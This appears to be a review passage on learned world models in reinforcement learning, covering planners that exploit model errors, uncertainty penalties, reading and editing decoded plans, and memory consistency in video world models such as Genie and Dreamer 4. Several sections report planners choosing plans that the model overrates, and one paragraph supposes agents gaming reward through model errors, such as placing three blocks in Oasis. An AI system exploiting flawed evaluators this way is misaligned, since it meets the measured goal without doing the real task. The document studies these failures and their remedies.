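Considering more plans can improve the predicted outcome while making the actual outcome worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) found the same pattern in real planners that used the cross-entropy method, which searches in rounds of sampling, like LeWM's planner on PushT. On Wall, a task where the agent must reach a goal through a door, they executed the current plan after each round of a single search in DINO-WM. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that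 an earlier plan had solved.

Wall is partly a special case because some position labels in its training data disagree with the images, and the planner exploited the resulting errors. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels succeeded 82% of the time. But the problem also occurred outside Wall. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and in seven of them the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

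The choice of planner matters too. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. In PointMaze, a navigation task, the predicted distance fell but the real distance did not. The cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap between predicted and real distance. Tian and colleagues likewise found no lost problems with this method in PointMaze, but their other results show that one task is not enough to call a planner safe.

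MuZero has more protection than these planners. Its search is much smaller and concentrates on moves its policy already favours, whereas these planners have no policy prior and can compare thousands of action sequences. MuZero also averages values instead of taking the single best estimate, although averaging can't remove an error shared by all the values below a move. During training, it keeps collecting data that can correct the mistakes its search exploits, whereas a planner using a frozen model can't correct them this way.

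### Penalties for uncertainty

A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty from estimates it considers uncertain. In the example above, a penalty of two standard deviations lowers every unfamiliar estimate by 0.3. With 100 unfamiliar plans, the chance of choosing one falls from 90% to 0.3%. But if a single unfamiliar plan had a true value of 0.8, the planner would choose it over the familiar one only about a quarter of the time.

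The penalty also has to reflect the real uncertainty. If the model estimated the standard deviation as 0.03 instead of 0.15, the planner would still choose one of the 100 bad plans 56% of the time.

The uncertainty estimate can come from disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. Pessimism based on an ensemble of value networks helped Chang and colleagues' modified MR.Q agent. Ensembles of dynamics networks look less dependable over long unrolls, because Berger and colleagues found that disagreement shrank while errors grew.

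For MuZero, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built uncertainty into the search itself. Their method, EMCTS, estimates the variance of each predicted reward and of the value at the end of each path. If these errors are independent, the variance of a path with $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat r_j]+\gamma^{2T}\,\mathrm{Var}[\hat v_T].$$

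For each action, EMCTS averages the standard deviations of all the paths below it to get $\sigma$, and the search uses $Q+\beta\sigma$ in place of $Q$. If 100 paths each have a standard deviation of 0.3, $\sigma$ is also 0.3. The same networks evaluate every path and may repeat the same mistake, so averaging may not reduce the error to 0.03, as it would if the paths' errors were independent.

With a positive $\beta$, the search favours uncertain actions, which helps the agent explore. Oren and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves leads to the large reward. MuZero with EMCTS solved the task, while ordinary MuZero was practically unable to. A third version used uncertainty to choose its actions but did not carry it through the search. It solved the size-40 grid in two of five runs and the size-50 grid in none.

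A negative $\beta$ would make the search pessimistic. Oren and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. Their results show that EMCTS helps an agent collect informative data, but they do not show that it prevents a planner from exploiting errors. The method also depends on a reliable measure of uncertainty, which is harder to get for MuZero's latent states than for positions in a small grid.

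### Checking plans and widening the data

Another remedy is to check whether a predicted future is consistent with the planned actions. Tian and colleagues trained a small inverse-dynamics network on real recordings. During planning, they penalised any plan whose actions differed from those the network inferred from the predicted states. Their world models predict one state for every five actions. Many different five-action sequences lead to the same next state, so the network infers only the sum of the five actions.

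This check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, it raised LeWM's success from 70% to 81% when the agent could replan along the way. The check changes how the planner ranks candidate plans, and it doesn't have to identify every bad one.

Failed plans were very hard to identify from the model's predictions alone. Tian and colleagues tested several measures for separating them from successful plans, rating each on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and no measure of how unusual the predicted states were exceeded 0.63.

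Warning signals worked better in Hansen and Wang (2026), *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a large world model, based on the design of Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated tasks. One of their three signals is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. Another is how much the prediction varies when the model starts from different random noise. All three signals tracked the real prediction error on 9,000 recorded sequences that the model had not trained on.

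The two results are compatible because Hansen and Wang tested on recorded behaviour, while Tian and colleagues tested on plans that a search had selected because the model predicted good outcomes. A signal that works on recorded behaviour may fail on plans that were selected because the model overrates them.

Hansen and Wang also used their signals to choose which new data to collect. This adapted the model to environments that were not in its training data, with as few as 50 real trajectories. Agrawal and colleagues, however, found that planning did not improve when they ran their gradient-based planner's action sequences in the real simulator and trained the model on the results. Planning did improve when they trained the model on states and actions with small changes chosen to make its prediction error as large as possible. The planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a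 tenth of the time.

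## Reading plans from search trees and decoded imagination

A person can also try to inspect an agent's plan directly. MuZero's search records a visit count, an average value, a policy prior and a predicted reward for every branch. The most-visited path from the root is the closest thing MuZero has to a plan. The latent states along it are unreadable grids of numbers, but a decoder can turn them into boards or screens. Dreamer builds no tree, but its actor can run inside the world model from the current latent state, and the decoder can turn the resulting sequence into a short video.

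Search trees are hard to read even without latent states. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model uses a tree's visit counts, values and risk estimates to answer questions about the search. The system first checks whether the tree holds enough evidence for an answer and extends the tree if it doesn't.

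Later moves in a plan read from the search tree can rest on few simulations. If the most-visited move at each step receives 60% of the visits to the position before it, a search of 100 simulations leaves only about 8 for the fifth move. Extending the tree gives later moves more visits, but the plan then comes from a larger search than the one that chose the agent's move.

### A decoded Gomoku search

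Guei and colleagues trained a decoder alongside their Gomoku agent and used it to decode part of a search tree. For each node, they drew the true board beside the board decoded from the latent state. The decoder reproduced the five legal positions accurately but produced blurry boards for the other five nodes, which could not occur in a game. One of these followed a move onto an occupied point, and the other four followed moves made after Black had already won.

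In one of the blurred positions, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The predicted value hardly changed, though a model that only detected rows of five might have switched its predicted winner. Three positions even further past the end of the game had higher values for Black than one of the legal positions in the tree.

The share of nodes past the end of the game rose in the last five moves and with larger searches, such as those with 1,600 simulations. Guei and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of valid moves. They can't mean a shortage of empty points, because a 15-by-15 board still has at least 185 of them after 40 moves. A likelier explanation is that the search keeps returning to a winning move once it has found one. Each simulation adds a new node, and every node below a winning move lies past the end of the game.

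These nodes probably do little to mislead the search, even when it runs many simulations on impossible boards, because the unrolled values in the researchers' 500 test games stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end of the game.

The pictures could show an observer that the model tracks the stones over a few imagined moves and that it represents these impossible positions differently from ordinary ones. They add little about the plan. Anyone who knows the rules of Gomoku can draw the board after any list of moves, so the plan is already readable from the moves, visit counts and values.

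An observer also could not have judged the values from the decoded boards, because the values past the end of the game were good even though the boards were blurred. Blur isn't a reliable sign of an illegal move either, because the same agent's decoder blurred some stones in real positions, and legal positions became blurry after 20 unrolled steps. Guei and colleagues show one tree and do not report how often illegal nodes blur in others.

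### Predicting the next five actions

If a decoded plan describes what the agent intends to do, it should help predict what the agent does. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested this on Sokoban with four agents in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. MuZero and Thinker plan in a learned model, but Thinker also learns how to use its model. DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a recurrent network that has no world model but improves when given more time to compute. IMPALA is an ordinary model-free agent.

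For each agent, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions from the current position and the action just chosen. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. They then gave the network extra information from inside the agent. For MuZero, this was the most-visited path in its search, including the predicted states and rewards.

With 50,000 training examples, that path raised accuracy for MuZero from 40% to 87%. If errors at the five steps were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain, while the hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. Adding MuZero's second and third most-visited paths did not clearly help.

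The 87% does not measure how often MuZero followed its plan, because MuZero searches again after every action and may change its plan, and the predictor can learn to correct for this. The agent also differed from the original MuZero. It used Thinker's world model with an added loss for predicting the screen, so its imagined states were already readable.

Chung and colleagues also tried simulated rollouts, but only for DRC and IMPALA. They trained a world model alongside each agent, ran the agent's policy inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. The predictions were even better than those from MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the world model was almost perfect.

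They then made the world models worse in three ways. One version had a quarter as many channels in part of the network. In another, the environment replaced 25% of the agent's actions with doing nothing, which a deterministic model can't represent. In the third, the screen showed the character up to one step from its true position. Predictions of the agent's actions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on its plans than when they were based on simulated rollouts.

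This may be because a search can choose a sensible move from roughly correct values even when the model's predicted screens are wrong. The smaller model, for example, generated screens of the character pushing a box through a wall. A policy running inside such a model receives screens unlike any it trained on and may act strangely. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two methods were tested on different agents, and each degraded setting had only one trained agent of each kind.

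Results for predicting events were less consistent. The researchers painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Hidden activations from DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the colour had no effect on reward. With degraded models, neither plans nor simulated rollouts were consistently better. A plan may therefore show the agent's next moves but not a side effect that matters to the person watching.

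Later work used simulated rollouts to predict failures. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, adapted Dreamer's recurrent state-space model to learn both the environment and an imitation of the agent's policy from training logs. Given a starting configuration, such as a parking layout, it imagines several episodes and estimates the chance that the agent will fail:

$$s(c)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t \Pr(\text{episode } k \text{ ends at } t)\;\hat y_{k,t}$$

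Here $K$ is the number of imagined episodes and $\hat y_{k,t}$ is the predicted chance of failure if episode $k$ ends at step $t$. On a standard measure of how well a ranking finds rare failures, DreamTest beat the strongest earlier method by 97% on parking, 12% on a simulated humanoid and 39% on a driving task. These are relative gains, so they don't show how often its warnings would be right.

The logs were also partly out of date. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 parking configurations with the final agent, 91 outcomes had changed, including 20 from success to failure. A model of an agent's past behaviour can therefore produce a convincing forecast that describes an earlier version of the agent.

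### Editing a plan to change the route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited plans inside DRC to test whether those plans affect behaviour, which prediction alone can't show. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of a Sokoban board, the direction from which the agent would next enter the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

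The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's activations at the squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for moving along the long route at the start of that route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally choose. The control used randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size.

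| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is much stronger evidence than a picture of the arrows, because changing the decoded plan changed a whole sequence of actions. In the examples shown, the remaining arrows also moved to match the new route. The controls varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points for the agent's route. The researchers also repeated the edit on the short route at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a single change would last.

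The kind of planning that produces the arrows is less certain. Bush and colleagues describe a search that works forward from boxes and backward from targets, and they found that the decoded plans improved when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found that editing the box directions changed later moves, but found no mechanism for comparing the values of alternative plans. The evidence that DRC stores a plan is therefore stronger than the evidence that it searches for one.

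### Details the decoder adds or leaves out

A decoder learns what observations usually look like, so it can draw a convincing scene from a latent state that doesn't specify one. For example, Hansen and Wang report that their large world model, when shown a maze that was not in its training data, may redraw it with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a familiar maze. This error is present before the model predicts anything, so any route it imagines starts from the wrong map.

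A decoder can also omit something the agent uses, as it seems to have done with the ball in Guei and colleagues' Breakout agent. To detect both kinds of error, a researcher could encode two recordings that differ only in the ball's path, then compare the latent states, the decoded images and the agent's action probabilities. If the probabilities change but the images don't, the decoder has left out something the agent uses. If changing a detail in the observation doesn't change the latent state, but the detail still appears in the decoded image, the decoder has added it.

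*LePlanner* (2026), which plans with frozen LeWM models, offers a simpler check for errors in imagined sequences. It compares three pictures of each moment: the real frame, the real frame after encoding and decoding, and the decoded prediction. A difference between the first two can't come from the dynamics function. *LePlanner* attributes it to the decoder, but the encoder may also have discarded some detail. A further difference in the third picture suggests an error in the prediction.

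In a task with two rooms, the first two decoded pictures matched the real ones almost perfectly. The third showed the agent stuck against the wall between the rooms, while the real agent went through the doorway and reached its target. A viewer could trust the third picture to show the model's error, but would have predicted the wrong outcome from it. In PushT, the decoder itself produced blurry pictures, so the paper warns against treating blur there as evidence about the world model.

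Decoded predictions can look right even when the agent fails. *Mind the Gap* (2026) decoded the predictions of a hierarchical planner built on LeWM and got recognisable images with the agent in about the right place. The planner still failed at control, which the paper attributes mainly to choosing poor intermediate goals or misjudging their timing.

Researchers sometimes attribute a wrong detail in a decoded image to the decoder without testing that explanation. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) decoded imagined sequences from LeWAM and found that irrelevant blocks were missing or in the wrong place. The paper interprets the missing blocks as evidence that the latent state ignores them, which agrees with its linear probes, and calls the misplaced ones decoder hallucinations. Both interpretations are plausible, but a block could also be misplaced because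 the latent state encodes its position poorly. Moving the real block and decoding again would help distinguish a decoder error from a poorly encoded position.

Editing the latent state directly is a more powerful check, but a failed edit proves little. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited DreamerV3, STORM and DIAMOND once during an imagined sequence and tracked the next eight predictions. Replacing part of the model's internal state with the version computed from the real observation improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task. Ten methods that had to estimate the correction mostly had small and inconsistent effects.

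So if an estimated edit has no effect, the edit may be wrong. The effect of a good edit can also fade. In an example from the platform game CoinRun, the replacement raised STORM's accuracy in drawing the terrain from 72% to 96%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70%, compared with 61% without the edit. Yao and colleagues measured only predictions, so their results don't show whether any agent would have acted differently.

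### When the most-visited branch repeats the policy

MuZero's visit counts reflect both the model's predictions and the policy network's prior over actions. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the counts in AlphaZero's search, which MuZero largely shares, approximate the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards high values but penalises departures from the prior.

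The selection rule shows why. After many visits, the competing moves have roughly equal scores. Calling that common score $\alpha$ and solving for the number of visits gives

$$N(a)\approx\frac{c\,P(a)\sqrt N}{\alpha-Q(a)}.$$

Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B 0.1, and the search values them at 0.5 and 0.6. With $c=1.25$ and 100 simulations, A receives about 75 visits and B about 25. If both values had been equal, A would have received 90 visits, so the model's predictions lowered A's count. The agent chose A because of the policy network's high probability, and a person who reads A's branch as the reason for the move would be mistaken.

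To check whether a branch ranks first because of the prior, the researcher can run the search again with every predicted reward and value set to the same number. If the branch still ranks first, the prior explains its position. To test a more specific explanation, such as "A was chosen because it leads to a capture three moves later", the researcher can remove that continuation, search again and see whether the first move changes. Removing A itself wouldn't test the explanation, because the agent would then have to choose something else.

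If the agent chooses the same move after this pruning, the move may still depend on the imagined futures, because another continuation could be equally good. The researcher would need to prune several continuations or lower their values together. Chung and colleagues' accurate predictions also don't establish that MuZero's moves depend on these futures. The most-visited path might predict MuZero's actions because it follows moves the policy network already rates as likely, and the researchers did not compare it with a path generated by that network alone.

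### Futures that Dreamer does not consult

A decoded video from DreamerV3 forecasts what its actor would do and what would follow. Even if the forecast is accurate, the actor doesn't generate it when choosing an action, and disabling the network that predicts future codes would leave the agent's actions unchanged. It is therefore false to say of a single decision that "the agent turned left because it imagined a reward there," even if imagined rewards taught it to turn left during training.

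If moving an object in the encoded state changes the action, the actor uses the object's present position. This edit doesn't show whether an imagined future shaped the policy. To test that, a researcher would have to train a second actor with that future altered, for example by setting its predicted reward to zero, and compare the two actors.

Pictures from Dreamer can still be useful as another kind of explanation. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, gave DreamerV3 a "reverse world model" that predicts the state that would have preceded a given action and outcome. They used it to explain failures in a simulated kitchen where an agent had to make coffee from odd ingredients. In each of four scenarios, someone had removed, moved or blocked an object.

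Seventy people tried to identify the cause of the agent's failure. All saw a video and four snapshots of the failure, and 37 also saw generated images of what the agent would have needed to find in order to act correctly. Those images significantly improved people's understanding of the failures and also raised their trust in the agent.

The agent's policy never uses the reverse model, so the images did not come from its decision process. Singh and colleagues had also deliberately overfitted the agent to unchanging layouts, so the images could help simply by showing the familiar layout with the missing object back in place. Putting the object back and running the agent again would test whether the object's absence caused the failure, without requiring any claim about what the agent had imagined.

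Some newer agents do use the images they generate to choose actions. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes an action, generates the frame it expects to follow, and uses that frame as an input when proposing the next action. It can repeat this for several actions before receiving a real observation, and can go back to compare alternatives. With such an agent, a researcher could replace one imagined frame with another and see whether the next action changes.

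## Whether large video world models keep a consistent state

Large video world models generate video of a scene in real time while a user or an agent moves through it. The user describes a place or supplies an image, then steers with a keyboard, camera controls or text. Google DeepMind's Genie models work this way, as does Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3. Some developers hope to train agents and robots in these generated worlds, where a cup left on a table should still be there when the agent comes back.

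### Frames, context and memory

Most of these models generate a frame or a short block of frames at a time. If $x_t$ is a frame and $a_t$ an action, the basic design is

$$x_{t+1}\sim p\big(x_{t+1}\mid x_{t-L+1},\dots,x_t,\;a_{t-L+1},\dots,a_t\big).$$

$L$ is the length of the context window, the recent frames that the model takes as input. In this design, the model has no other record of the world. Once the last frame showing a chest leaves the window, the model can't determine from its input whether the chest is there, so it generates whatever usually appears in such a place.

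Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, was especially bad at keeping a consistent state. Willison (2024) noted that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground replaced the surroundings with a new world. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that Oasis has a context of only 1.6 seconds. After a player looks at the sky for two seconds, every frame in that context shows sky.

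Developers have tried four main remedies:

- **Longer context.** The model keeps more of the history, but each new frame then takes more computation.
- **Retrieval.** HY-WorldPlay and Matrix-Game 3 look up old frames whose camera view overlaps the current one. Matrix-Game 3.5 retrieves patches of old frames and aligns them with the new view.
- **Recurrent memory.** SANA-WM adds a recurrent state to its attention layers, much as Dreamer's vector $h_t$ carries information forward.
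- **Explicit 3D maps.** Methods such as Gaussian splatting store the scene's geometry and render it from any position.

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao et al., 2026) compared three kinds of access to past frames in one model, LingBot-World v2, without retraining it. It scored how well the model reproduced the surroundings when the camera turned away and then back. The model scored 0.61 with recent frames only, 0.69 with the full history, and 0.69 with recent frames plus old ones that overlapped the current view. Choosing the right old frames therefore seems to recover most of what a longer context offers, and it took 263 seconds per video, compared with 322 for the full history.

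Even a perfect record of past frames can omit part of the true state. For example, a locked gate may look exactly like an unlocked one. *WorldRuler* (2026) makes this point when it describes systems that keep object states and rules in a program and use the video model to draw the result. Such a program can store a variable that no frame shows, but a person or another model has to write the rules.

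Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, attributes part of the inconsistency to the software that runs the models, which often discards a model's internal state between requests. A planner then can't restore an earlier state to try another action from it. This would matter for tree search, but it doesn't explain why models lose track of a scene within one continuous session.

### Minutes of video and seconds of memory

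Announcements often give the length of a session, which is easy to confuse with the length of the model's memory. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that the model runs at 720p and 24 frames per second, stays largely consistent for several minutes, and has a visual memory reaching back about one minute. Their evidence is a set of recordings, including one in which the trees beside a Greek temple look the same after leaving the view and returning.

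Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes the next version, which uses Gemini models to help keep its worlds coherent. DeepMind warns that object permanence can still drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. It says interaction is limited to a few minutes, while gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) puts the limit at about two minutes. Google opened the model to AI Ultra subscribers in November 2026, according to Rivas and Kumar's *Genie 4 is now available* (2026).

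Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a world model that generates 720p video at 24 frames per second in sessions with no preset length. Session length doesn't measure consistency, because the model could generate video for an hour and still fail to reproduce a building that the user passed ten seconds earlier.

Dreamer 4 generates a smaller picture (640 by 360 pixels) at 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor. Its context is 9.6 seconds, and Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stay consistent for longer than that. They had human players try 16 Minecraft tasks inside Dreamer 4 and other models, such as building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The players could complete 14 tasks in Dreamer 4, 5 in the larger version of Oasis, and none in Lucid, another Minecraft model.

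### Returning to the same place

*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Genie 3, by having the camera leave a scene and return. In half the cases, the camera returns to an earlier view. In the other half, it sees the same scene from a new position, for example by looking back at a house after passing it. A model can pass the first test by reproducing an earlier frame, but not the second, because no earlier frame shows the scene from that position.

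In the end-to-end version of the test, each model generated the whole trip in 60 cases. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then compared the first frame with the frame on return and gave scores from 0 to 1. In the table, the "scene" score measures whether the two frames show the same specific place, and the "layout" score measures whether surfaces, depths and overlaps agree.

| Model | Scene, old view | Layout, old view | Scene, new view | Layout, new view |
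|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Happy Oyster | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Genie 3 did best on every measure, which gives DeepMind's recordings some independent support. But its layouts were much less reliable from new positions, and in some cases the camera returned to a different scene. The judge, like Genie 3, is a Google model. Human raters broadly supported its preferences between models, but agreed with it less on some of the new-view tasks.

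A low score in this version could come from poor memory, a camera that went the wrong way, or picture quality that decayed during the trip. To separate these, Si and colleagues also gave the six open models a real recorded history and had them generate only the last turn. Matrix-Game 3.5 then had the best layout scores of the six for new views, but it came fifth when it had generated the history itself. Its retrieval evidently works when the stored frames are right. MuZero's model has a similar weakness, since it is less accurate after a long unroll than one step from a real observation.

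*MemoBench* (2026) tested whether objects reappear correctly after leaving the view, and no model scored above 0.6 on that measure. Models without camera control had inflated consistency scores because they generated nearly still video. *R2M-Bench* (2026) addresses this by comparing how similar a place looks on return with how similar other pairs of frames from the same video are. A model gets credit only if the original and return views are more alike than those other pairs.

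### Realistic pictures and lasting events

Zhou and colleagues measured picture quality separately from memory in nine models. They also tested events that should continue while the camera looks elsewhere. These are five of the models:

| Model | Picture quality | Surroundings on return | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| YUME | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| DreamX-World | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
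| LingBot-World | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

HY-WorldPlay was best at bringing back people, objects and surroundings, but ranked seventh of nine in picture quality. DreamX-World ranked second in picture quality but had the worst score for recovering the scene's 3D structure. If a video model loses the details of a particular kitchen, it can generate a different one that is just as sharp and well lit, and a viewer who sees only the second kitchen can't tell that it has changed. A decoder can likewise fill in details missing from a latent state.

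Consistency after one return of the camera is also weak evidence of consistency after the next. When the camera turned away and back three times, the average score for objects' appearance fell by 0.23 between the first and third returns, and the score for people's faces fell by 0.22. Some of this decline came from the camera ending up at slightly wrong angles, but the score for surroundings still fell by 0.15 when the researchers kept only cases in which the camera had left and returned properly.

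For the event scores, each case has an initial state, an action and an expected result, and a language model answers eight yes-or-no questions about the video. If the event never visibly starts, all eight answers count as wrong. HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of its events, so its score of 0.29 means that it got about 93% of the questions right when the event did start. LingBot-World must have started at least 87.5% of its events, because one of its sub-scores is that high, so its accuracy on started events is at most 92%. The large gap between the two models therefore comes mostly from whether they carry out the instruction at all. It is weak evidence of which one keeps better track of an event out of view, especially as HY-WorldPlay may have started only the easier events.

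Other work reports worse results for events the camera does not see. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) designed tests in which water pours or ice melts while the camera looks away or something blocks the view. If a glass is filling under a tap, the water should be higher when the camera returns, so a model that retrieves the old frame perfectly gets the state wrong. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models and found this error. Objects tended to resume from the state they were in when the camera left them. In the one model family for which the paper compares sizes, the score for state on return was 0.66 with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.62 with 14 billion.

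These results are hard to reconcile with the 93% above. Perhaps some of the yes-or-no questions have the same right answer whether the event continued or paused. *LiveWorld* (2026) proposes to fix the pausing with a separate component that keeps updating the parts of the world that are out of view and passes the result to the video generator when they come back into frame.

### Hidden objects inside the networks

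When an object disappears from a video, the network may still hold information about it, as with the ball missing from MuZero's decoded Breakout frames. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) looked for such information in V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder turns a clip into latent features and whose predictor fills in the features of hidden parts. They rendered a moving ball, hid the strip it was moving through, and made two versions of what followed, one with the ball still there and one without. They then checked whether the model's prediction was closer to the encoding of the version with the ball or the one without it.

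In the second-largest of the three versions tested, the prediction matched the world with the ball in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared, but in none of them about a quarter of a second later. A trace of the ball remained in the prediction, but it was too weak to change which world the prediction matched. A probe could still detect the ball's presence perfectly from the encoder's features, so the predictor mostly failed to carry forward information that the encoder had.

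The failure depends partly on the test conditions and partly on training. When the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA 2's own training, the same version kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds. After 3,000 further training steps on scenes of balls going into boxes, the predictor's score for a ball hidden in a box rose from 0.05 to 1.00. Its accuracy on IntPhys, which tests whether a model can tell possible videos from impossible ones, rose from 84% to 93%. Training on similar scenes without boxes also raised the IntPhys result, so IntPhys is a poor guide to whether a model keeps track of hidden objects.

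V-JEPA 2 took no actions in these tests. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) probed FloWM, an interactive model, in a setting where an agent walks around a room of sliding blocks. FloWM stores features in a map of the floor and keeps five copies of it, one for stationary blocks and one for each of four directions of movement. The model received 70 frames, then 70 actions without frames, and the probes were tested on identifying the exact floor cell of each block.

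A probe that read one cell at a time located 66% of the blocks that were out of view, and a large probe that read the whole map located 89%. The large probe has more than half as many parameters as FloWM, so it may have computed some positions itself. When blocks moved diagonally, a motion that none of the five copies follows, the large probe located 4%. Fine-tuning FloWM on diagonal movement, with new probes, raised this only to 11%.

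A simple tracker that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers found 93% of the diagonal blocks, but it received block masks and nearly exact positions from the simulator. The comparison shows how much the form of a memory can matter when the input is good, but the tracker might not beat FloWM if it had to work from pixels.

Video models also contain information about physics in general. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph et al., 2026) found that physical variables become readable quite suddenly, about a third of the way through the network's layers. The directions that encode movement were almost at right angles to those that separate possible from impossible events. The models therefore seem to learn separate codes for the two tasks, whereas a physics engine would use the same positions and velocities for both.

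*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes can also tell plausible from implausible videos using the internal states of video generators such as WAN and CogVideoX. On average, probes did this better with the generators' states than with those of models built to encode video. This is evidence of general knowledge about how things move, but a model could have plenty of that knowledge and still lose track of an object once it is hidden from view.

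### Training agents inside generated worlds

Dreamer 4 provides the best evidence that practice in such a model can carry over to the real task. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft, with no access to the game. The agent first learned to imitate the players and then practised inside the world model. They then tested it in the real game over 1,000 hour-long episodes.

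The Dreamer 4 agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. A large vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the world model improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, with larger gains on the harder items.

This success did not require the model to keep a world consistent for long. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, while the model's context covers 192 frames. During the test, the real game stored the map and inventory, and the agent took each goal from a fixed list of subtasks. The imagined sequences only had to be right over short stretches, and a value network estimated what came afterwards.

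Dreamer 4's world model was frozen while the agent practised. Lu and colleagues' Pong agents also practised with a frozen model, but the policies they learned failed in the real game. Dreamer 4 likely avoided this partly because its policy started from human play, whereas the Pong policies started from scratch. Training also penalised Dreamer 4's policy for moving far from human play, which would have kept it in situations where the model had plenty of data.

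Two other design choices guard against overly optimistic predictions. The recordings for imitation included extra examples of successful attempts, but the world model's loss at that stage used only an ordinary sample, because otherwise the model could have learned that attempts nearly always succeed. The world model also doesn't receive the agent's current task as input. A diamond usually turns up in recordings labelled "mine a diamond", so a model that received the label could predict a diamond whatever the agent did.

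An agent could exploit some of the remaining errors. Items in Dreamer 4's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, and a policy might learn to wait for a useless item to turn into a valuable one. Oasis would be easier to exploit because, after a player places a few blocks, it often fills in a large structure that nobody built. An agent rewarded for building walls there could learn to place three blocks and stop. These are predictions about what a policy would learn, whereas planners have been observed exploiting DINO-WM's errors on the Wall task.

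The evidence for the Genie models so far consists of demonstrations. Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed SIMA, DeepMind's agent for 3D games, in worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals to reach. Genie 3 did not receive the goals, so it could not simply draw the requested outcome, but SIMA's success was still in a generated world. In a robotics example from Google DeepMind, a Gemini model writes a plan and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the video. A caption such as "the gripper lifts the cup" may lead the model to draw a lifted cup whether or not the grip would have held. Testing this would require running the same plan on a real robot.
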